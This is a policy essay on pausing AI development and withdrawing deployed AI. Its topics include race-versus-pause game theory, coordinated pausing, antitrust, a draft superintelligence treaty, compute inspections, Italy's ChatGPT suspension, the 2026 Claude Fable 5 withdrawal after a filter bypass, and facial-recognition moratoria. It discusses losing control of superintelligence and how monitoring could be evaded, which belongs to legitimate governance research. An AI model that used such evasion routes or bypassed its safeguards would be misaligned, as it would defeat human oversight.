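- **Safety (s).** A country that pauses takes every precaution, so s is 1. For a country that races, s is 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins.
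- **The cost of losing control (C).** Both countries bear this cost. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **The winner's advantage (W).** The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, which is nothing if W is 1.
- **The capability gap (Δ).** This is how far the leader is ahead.
- **Uncertainty (σ).** The less anyone knows about what superintelligence requires, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

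Let P be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the leader, P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard has the remaining chance. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. If the other country pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the other country races, it does better by pausing when

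C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last two columns, Δ = 0.2, so the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race.

| | Two level countries | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest C for pausing if the other pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Lowest C for pausing if the other races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If neither country is ahead and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each country pauses regardless of what the other does. When one country is ahead and C is 3, the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Once C passes 3.6, the laggard also does better by pausing, because it can expect the leader to pause.

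A moratorium can therefore serve each country's own interest if its leaders are afraid enough of losing control. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and new government safety institutes as signs that this fear is growing. But few of these signs show what a government would give up. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

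The weakest assumption is that pausing removes the danger completely. In this model, even if both countries pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, but with no chance of losing control. If a careful country still ran a 10 per cent risk, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the thresholds for two level countries would rise from 1.6 to 6.0 and from 8.9 to 28.6. Leaders who doubted that extra time would make AI safe would have much less reason to pause, however frightened they were.

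### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa restrictions on firearms, one of Maas's examples of delay, show how heavily restraint depends on rivals. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the case famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon copied them. Within a few decades, warlords were sending thousands of gunners into battle.

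The Tokugawa family won control of Japan in the early 1600s. Their government confined gunmaking to licensed smiths and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin argued that the samurai, a large and powerful class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Japan could also safely neglect guns because it was hard to invade and had no strong enemy nearby.

Historians of Japan object that guns never disappeared. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes how farmers kept many guns to drive off boar and deer. Regional lords kept arsenals too. Peace is also a simpler explanation for the fall in military demand than a preference for swords, since Japan fought no major war for two centuries after the government crushed a rebellion in 1638. The gun rules helped the Tokugawa keep potential rivals weak.

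These objections seriously weaken the claim that Japan gave up the gun. Still, Japanese military firearms changed little while European ones improved, and for two centuries no foreign power took advantage. That ended in July 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. He returned with a larger squadron in 1854 and got a treaty. Japanese lords were soon buying Western rifles and cannon, and the Tokugawa government fell in 1868.

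Guns were only part of Japan's weakness against Perry, who also had steamships and an industrial economy behind him. But the Tokugawa could hold back on guns for so long because they had defeated their rivals at home and faced few abroad, and no AI company or government is in that position.

### Coordinated pausing

Companies that cannot ignore their rivals could agree in advance on when all of them would stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme in 2023. It has five steps:

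1. Developers or outside testers check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
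5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The scheme could take four forms:

| Form | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
| Contract between developers | The developers | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
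| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the most promising form of their scheme in the near term, but that the law should eventually require pausing. Their scheme improves on the 2023 open letter because a test result triggers the pause. But they don't define what counts as failing a test or which models count as similar, and companies would fight hardest over those definitions. A company might exaggerate a danger to delay its competitors, whether to keep its lead or to catch up.

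### Competition law

The contract between developers could also be illegal. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law forbids those that restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to limit output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

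In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for a similar agreement. They had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were withholding a benefit from the public, whereas AI companies that agreed to pause would say they were preventing harm. Alaga and Schuett note that American courts may not accept that defence if the agreement reduces competition.

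On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (ABC15, 2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the companies from new competitors.

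Other officials thought existing law already allowed enough cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. A similar policy would probably let AI companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but it would not clearly let them agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. A joint pause depends most on agreements about pace and release, so the legal risk is greatest where a pause needs cooperation most.

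### National law and a treaty

A statute avoids this problem because companies that obey it are not making a private agreement. It also binds companies that would never have joined one. But it does little to restrain laboratories abroad. When the first countries restricted data centres, some of the construction moved elsewhere.

The United States can slow Chinese developers without their consent by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But these export controls also give Beijing a reason to see any proposed joint limit as an attempt to keep it behind.

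Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a full treaty might contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. Their draft therefore starts with the United States and China and tries to bring in everyone else:

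- **Training limits.** Countries ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips.** Owners may keep groups larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** Countries ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.
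- **Enforcement.** Members start with diplomacy and sanctions, and may go on to disrupt a project that continues.

People could keep using existing AI models, so the draft restricts development much more than use. The chip limit fits the training limits fairly well. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

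The exit condition is less precise. Possible grounds for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in solving AI control problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. Governments would also have to interview researchers about their work, which could help an authoritarian state monitor its scientists. The MIRI team replies that a private company's control of superintelligence would concentrate far more power. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon.

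### What inspectors could count

No government would keep a treaty to pause for long unless it could check that others were keeping it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits built into the chips. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty. The table draws on both papers.

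| What inspectors look for | What helps them | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few factories make almost all of them | Factories in countries that refuse inspection |
| Chips already sold | Large data centres hold most of the computing power | Smuggling, stockpiles and military sites |
| Large training runs | The most capable models need 10,000 chips or more | Spreading a run across many small sites |
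| Better algorithms | Perhaps only thousands of people can do the research | AI that does the research itself |
| Copies of a trained model | Inspectors can watch the developer's computers | The weights fit on a portable drive and are easy to copy |

The items near the top are physical and expensive, so inspectors could count them. Algorithms are much harder to track, and improvements in them weaken every limit based on computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today would fall below the treaty's threshold for a ban in about two years and below its threshold for monitoring in just over six. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten those periods to about 7 and 20 months. Both papers therefore propose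 restricting research, even though it is the hardest activity to police.

Some losses of control may be permanent. With enough effort, governments could recover chips from hidden facilities, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method or prove that they have deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore argues that a pause has to start before anyone trains such a model, and that nobody will recognise the last safe moment in advance.

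He recommends that governments start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated and fund better monitoring. These steps could be useful even to governments that never pause AI and don't share MIRI's expectations. But he also wants to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to locate, but it would also give large cloud companies more power over everyone else.

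Barnett cites START as a precedent for intrusive inspections. Under these nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites. This shows that enemies can accept such checks, but missiles had no everyday civilian use, while hospitals and banks can use the same chips that train a dangerous model.

### Washington, Beijing and the companies in late 2026

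In September 2026 the US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but by the end of November they had not agreed to slow down. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and China called it AI. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

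Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

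The same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi has called for international cooperation on AI and for keeping it under human control, but those calls do not amount to accepting a limit on development.

An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China has good reasons to refuse a limit. Chinese models are catching up, and China is adding power stations much faster than the United States. A joint slowdown would preserve the American lead, and Amodei's September essay made this explicit by combining slower development with tighter export controls. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

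The incident channel could still be useful, because coordinated pausing depends on developers hearing about each other's failures. Barnett also recommends exchanging information as a first step towards inspections.

American companies also disagreed. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, endorsed Amodei's call in September, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resisted it. According to The Brussels Times, both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, while the leading laboratories would keep their position if everyone slowed down together. Huang has since resigned over an unrelated scandal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

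Hassabis's support did not commit Google to anything. A competitor can endorse a slowdown in principle and keep releasing models while Anthropic waits, as one would expect from the payoff table.

### Acting alone

Whether to pause alone depends largely on how far ahead a company or country is. The following figures come from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, with the same values as before:

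| | Chance that the country that may pause wins | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Level countries, both race | 50% | 15% |
| Level countries, one pauses | 18% | 12% |
| Leader and laggard, both race | 88% | 15% |
| Leader and laggard, leader pauses | 62% | 6% |

A country that pauses alone while in the lead removes more than half of the danger and will probably still win. A country that pauses alone while level with its rival gives up most of its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger, because the rival usually wins. The figures again assume that a careful winner runs no risk.

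The leading American companies are close together, while the United States as a whole has a longer lead over China. An American law that slowed all of these companies together would therefore be safer for them than a long pause by one alone, though MIRI estimates that it would gain only about six months.

The best argument for a company to pause even if its rivals don't is that the company itself causes some of the danger. OpenAI did not need Google's agreement to stop its own agents from breaking into other people's computers. A decision that a company makes without coordinating with its rivals also raises little risk under competition law.

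The argument against pausing alone is strongest for long pauses. A careful company that falls far behind loses customers and researchers, and has less influence over the models people use. It may also leave the most important decisions to its least cautious competitor.

A promise to continue a pause only if others join would reduce this risk. But competitors must be careful about making such offers, and Alaga and Schuett advise developers who report a danger to each other not to encourage a pause. Governments have more freedom. Congress, for example, could pass a limit on training that takes effect only once inspectors confirm that China is applying the same limit.

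## Withdrawing or limiting AI that is already in use

A treaty on training would leave existing models in use in hospitals, offices and classrooms. AI's default role depends more on what these places let people do with current models than on who builds the next one, and often nobody makes that choice deliberately. For example, when a supplier adds an AI feature to software that an office already owns, staff start using it unless a manager turns it off.

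### How much people depend on AI

About 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT every week in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, which several OpenAI employees helped to write. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. But in a Gallup survey of American employees in late 2025, only 12 per cent used AI at work every day, and about half did not use it at work at all.

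The number of users is a poor measure of dependence, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could easily stop. Dependence is more worrying when people do a job worse without the tool than they did before they had it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

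Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date, so their doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

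The clinics did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the change. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The comparison covers 1,443 examinations over six months, so seasonal changes could also explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill and treats the result as an early signal.

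A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 had less alarming results. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

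| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' detection fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the AI is removed. If so, staff would recover their skills during a pause. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did not improve significantly with the AI, so they probably relied on it very little, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An organisation considering a pause should therefore test whether its own staff can still manage without the tool.

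### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March.

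On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to meet most of them by the end of the month:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- justify training on personal data by consent or "legitimate interest", a ground in EU law, and stop relying on its contract with users
- let people object to the use of their data, and have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted
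- ask users their age, and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

The service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published the notice, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and begun asking new Italian users for their date of birth. It said it could not yet correct false statements but offered to delete them. The Garante considered these changes enough for the service to restart but kept investigating.

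Few of the pauses in earlier chapters had such a clear exit condition. The list of what OpenAI had to do was public, so its rivals and users knew the requirements too. But the redesign was limited to data protection. The Garante had no power to decide whether schools should use chatbots or employers rely on them, and nobody else in Italy used the four weeks to consider those questions.

The investigation ended in December 2024 with a fine of 15 million euros. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users. OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

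The court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, so the judgment did not clear the company (PPC Land, 2026). EU data law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its European base. OpenAI had no EU base when the Garante imposed the halt in March 2023, but it set one up in Ireland during the investigation. Italy therefore gained mostly the changes that OpenAI made in four weeks to get its service back.

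### What Italians did without ChatGPT

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension to estimate how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for tools that disguise a user's location and used Tor, a network that does the same, more often. The economists concluded that people had quickly found ways round the block, and that finding them had disrupted their work.

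Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), however, used daily output data from more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. The 50 per cent fall is not a sound estimate of the effect of losing AI, because other AI coding tools remained available in Italy and people had not yet had time to reorganise their work around ChatGPT. A ban today would probably disrupt work far more.

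The evidence that people got round Italy's block on ChatGPT is more useful. Unlike drivers on a car-free Sunday, people in Italy could avoid the restriction by making their connection appear to come from France. The suspension therefore mainly stopped people who did not know how to do this or who obeyed the rule.

### The American withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of organisations defending computer networks and infrastructure could use, but it had filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.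 The company could not sort its users by nationality, so that evening it withdrew both models from everyone.

Commerce used export controls, which usually restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad but can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of it. According to Anthropic, the order cited "national security authorities".

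The Israeli legal scholar Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but said this should happen under a process set out in statute.

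The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a new filter to block the demonstrated method.

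The withdrawal changed no published rule. An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release, and stated that this did not authorise compulsory licensing. After the withdrawal, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it in restricted tiers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes officials restricting and releasing models that summer "with few rules or transparency". In July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to shut down a system after certain incidents. The bill had not become law by early October.

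Companies may still change how they control access to AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that could distinguish foreigners from Americans could obey a similar order without cutting off every user, but it would have to collect more personal information.

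The withdrawal resembled an aircraft grounding, but an airline can usually read why a regulator grounded its planes. A developer preparing its next model in July 2026 could not look up the standard it had to meet. Officials had a fair reason to keep the method of bypassing the filters secret, because attackers could have copied it, but they could still have published the test a model must pass.

### Pauses on police facial recognition

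Italy and the United States each stopped whole products. A government can instead restrict a single use, as many American cities and states did with police use of facial recognition. Police use the technology to compare a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces. In 2019 tests, the federal standards agency found that many systems wrongly matched Black and Asian faces more often than white ones. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match.

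San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in May 2019, and other cities followed with bans or moratoria. Some of these restrictions later ended or changed, in quite different ways:

| Where | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| California | Use with police body cameras, from January 2020 | Expired after three years with no replacement |
| Virginia | Local police use without the legislature's approval, from July 2021 | Legislature allowed it under conditions from July 2022 |
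| New Orleans | Police use, from December 2020 | Council allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022 |
| New York State | Use in schools, from December 2020 | State officials studied it, then banned it in September 2023 |

Virginia's legislature came closest to using a pause to redesign the rules. Its 2022 law requires a facial recognition system to score at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests, bars police from making an arrest on the basis of a match alone, and makes departments publish figures on their use of the technology. New York's restriction applied to schools, but it is the clearest case of a study deciding the outcome. California's moratorium had an end date but did not require any work to be done before then, and a bill to make it permanent failed in 2022.

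New Orleans reversed its ban because violent crime had risen and officials wanted every available tool, but police did not keep to the limits set by the new rules. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending officers automatic alerts when it recognised wanted people in the street, although the council had allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief had suspended the alerts a month earlier. The newspaper had also found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around bans on their own departments' use of facial recognition, as Italians had got around the ban on ChatGPT, by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

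On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, Amazon imposed a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching software, Rekognition. Groups searching for missing children could continue to use it. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write suitable rules. Congress did not write them, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. Other suppliers, including Clearview AI, kept selling to police throughout.

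Amazon defined the restricted use narrowly. When it emerged in 2024 that the FBI had started a project with Rekognition, Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that the software had many other functions. That may be true, but outsiders could not check which functions the FBI was using.

A pause on one use is easier to sustain than a general pause, because few people lose anything and those who do can say exactly what they lose. Its weakness is that the boundary around that use must be enforced, and a city can do this only if someone records when officers run a search, for what purpose and on whose system.

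### Who may stop a system and who may restart it

In the cases above, a privacy regulator, an export office, several legislatures and a company each used whatever powers they had. Perez examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. He excluded reports in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

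Companies' own decisions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, government agencies for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Only 32 came from a cut-off inside the system itself. In 506 of the 632 cases where someone could have been able to stop the system but was not, Perez found that a technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Systems that act with little supervision, such as driverless cars, usually lacked the technical means instead.

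The first figure partly reflects the database, which collects things that went wrong, so a system that someone quietly switched off in time may never appear in it. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was over. The finding about legal authority is less reliable. Two AI models did the initial sorting and agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the differences under rules he had set in advance. He also classed deepfakes and similar material as a legal gap, though arguably no reliable technology exists to screen them out.

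His survey of 40 instruments, including statutes, technical standards and companies' safety policies, depends less on such judgements. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those deal with stopping a system that is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but the organisation using the system decides when to use it, and no public authority may order anyone to do so.

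None of the 40 specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In practice, whoever ordered the stop decides this afterwards. The Garante did so publicly within two weeks, while Commerce did so privately.

### A pause in a benefits office

In a hypothetical example, a public agency decides 400,000 disability and housing benefit claims a year through 200 local offices. Staff already use AI to translate letters and summarise files. Suppliers now offer a tool that recommends whether to approve each claim. The agency announces a one-year pause on new uses of AI while it decides which to allow.

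An organization pausing new AI first has to find out what it already uses, or nobody will know what counts as new. This takes about two months. Managers list the AI features in their software, and staff can report without penalty that they have been pasting case notes into a chatbot at home. If a supplier adds an AI feature in an update during the year-long pause, the feature stays off, even though such features are usually on by default.

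Some exemptions from the pause are easy to justify, such as those for security updates or software that reads documents aloud to blind claimants. A named official grants them, publishes the reasons and sets an expiry date for each. If there are many requests, the pause is probably too broad, as the American funding pause on virus research was.

Staff also need to stay able to work without AI. Each caseworker handles claims without it one day a fortnight, and supervisors compare the results with those from AI-assisted claims. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills fade, so the agency has to measure this itself. Regular practice would also let staff keep working if the agency had to switch off a faulty system.

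The agency would learn little about the new tool from a total halt, so it allows a limited trial. For two months, the tool makes recommendations that caseworkers do not see when they decide claims. During this phase, the agency can measure how often the tool is wrong without affecting anyone, but it cannot learn how staff would react to the advice. For the next six months, 20 randomly chosen offices use the tool on real claims and 20 others serve as a comparison. The Polish doctors may have performed worse without AI because they used it on other days, so the comparison offices do not use the tool at all.

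Independent reviewers then check a sample of decisions. Suppose that 10 per cent of decisions are now wrong and the agency wants to detect a fall to 8 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of claims to check in each group is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08. This gives about 3,200. But claims from one office resemble each other, since they share a manager and a neighbourhood. If the correlation between them is 0.002, checking m claims in an office is worth only m/[1 + 0.002(m − 1)] independent ones, which can never exceed 500. Twenty offices would need to have about 240 claims checked each. With only six offices in each group, no amount of checking would be enough, so a small pilot in a few willing offices could not settle the question.

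From the start, a paid panel of claimants and caseworkers helps decide what counts as a serious mistake, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose their home, while one who is wrongly approved costs the agency money. The panel sees the results when managers do and can demand an immediate review if a pattern of errors appears. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands based on averaged income, shows why this matters. People complained for about three years that the debts were wrong before the government stopped using the method in 2019.

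The agency publishes the exit condition before the trial begins. The tool passes if the trial offices make fewer wrong decisions than the comparison offices, if wrong refusals do not rise among disabled people or those who need an interpreter, and if staff can still decide claims accurately without the tool. An outside auditor reports the result. The general pause ends after 12 months whatever happens, and every later tool has to pass the same test. A tool that fails stays out of use until its supplier changes it and applies again. If the auditor is late, the head of the agency has to decide within three months on the evidence available and explain the decision publicly.

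The pause harms people who need benefits by making them wait longer. Suppose the tool would cut the average wait from six weeks to four. In the 180 offices without it, 360,000 claimants a year would each wait two weeks longer, 720,000 weeks in total, and some would fall behind on rent. If the tool would also raise the share of wrong decisions from 10 to 12 per cent, the pause would spare 7,200 of those claimants a wrong decision. Even if the agency knew this in advance, each wrong decision would have to do at least as much harm as 100 weeks of waiting for the pause to be worthwhile.

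Some wrong refusals may be that harmful, if they lead to eviction or serious illness, but most are probably not. The agency can reduce the loss by paying claimants something while they wait, hiring temporary staff, or reviewing the trial after three months and releasing the tool early if it is clearly better. The early review needs a stricter standard, because each extra look at the results adds a chance of being misled by luck. The agency could also narrow the pause. If most of the time saved comes from sorting documents and booking appointments, it should let offices use AI for those tasks straight away and hold back only the part that recommends who gets paid.
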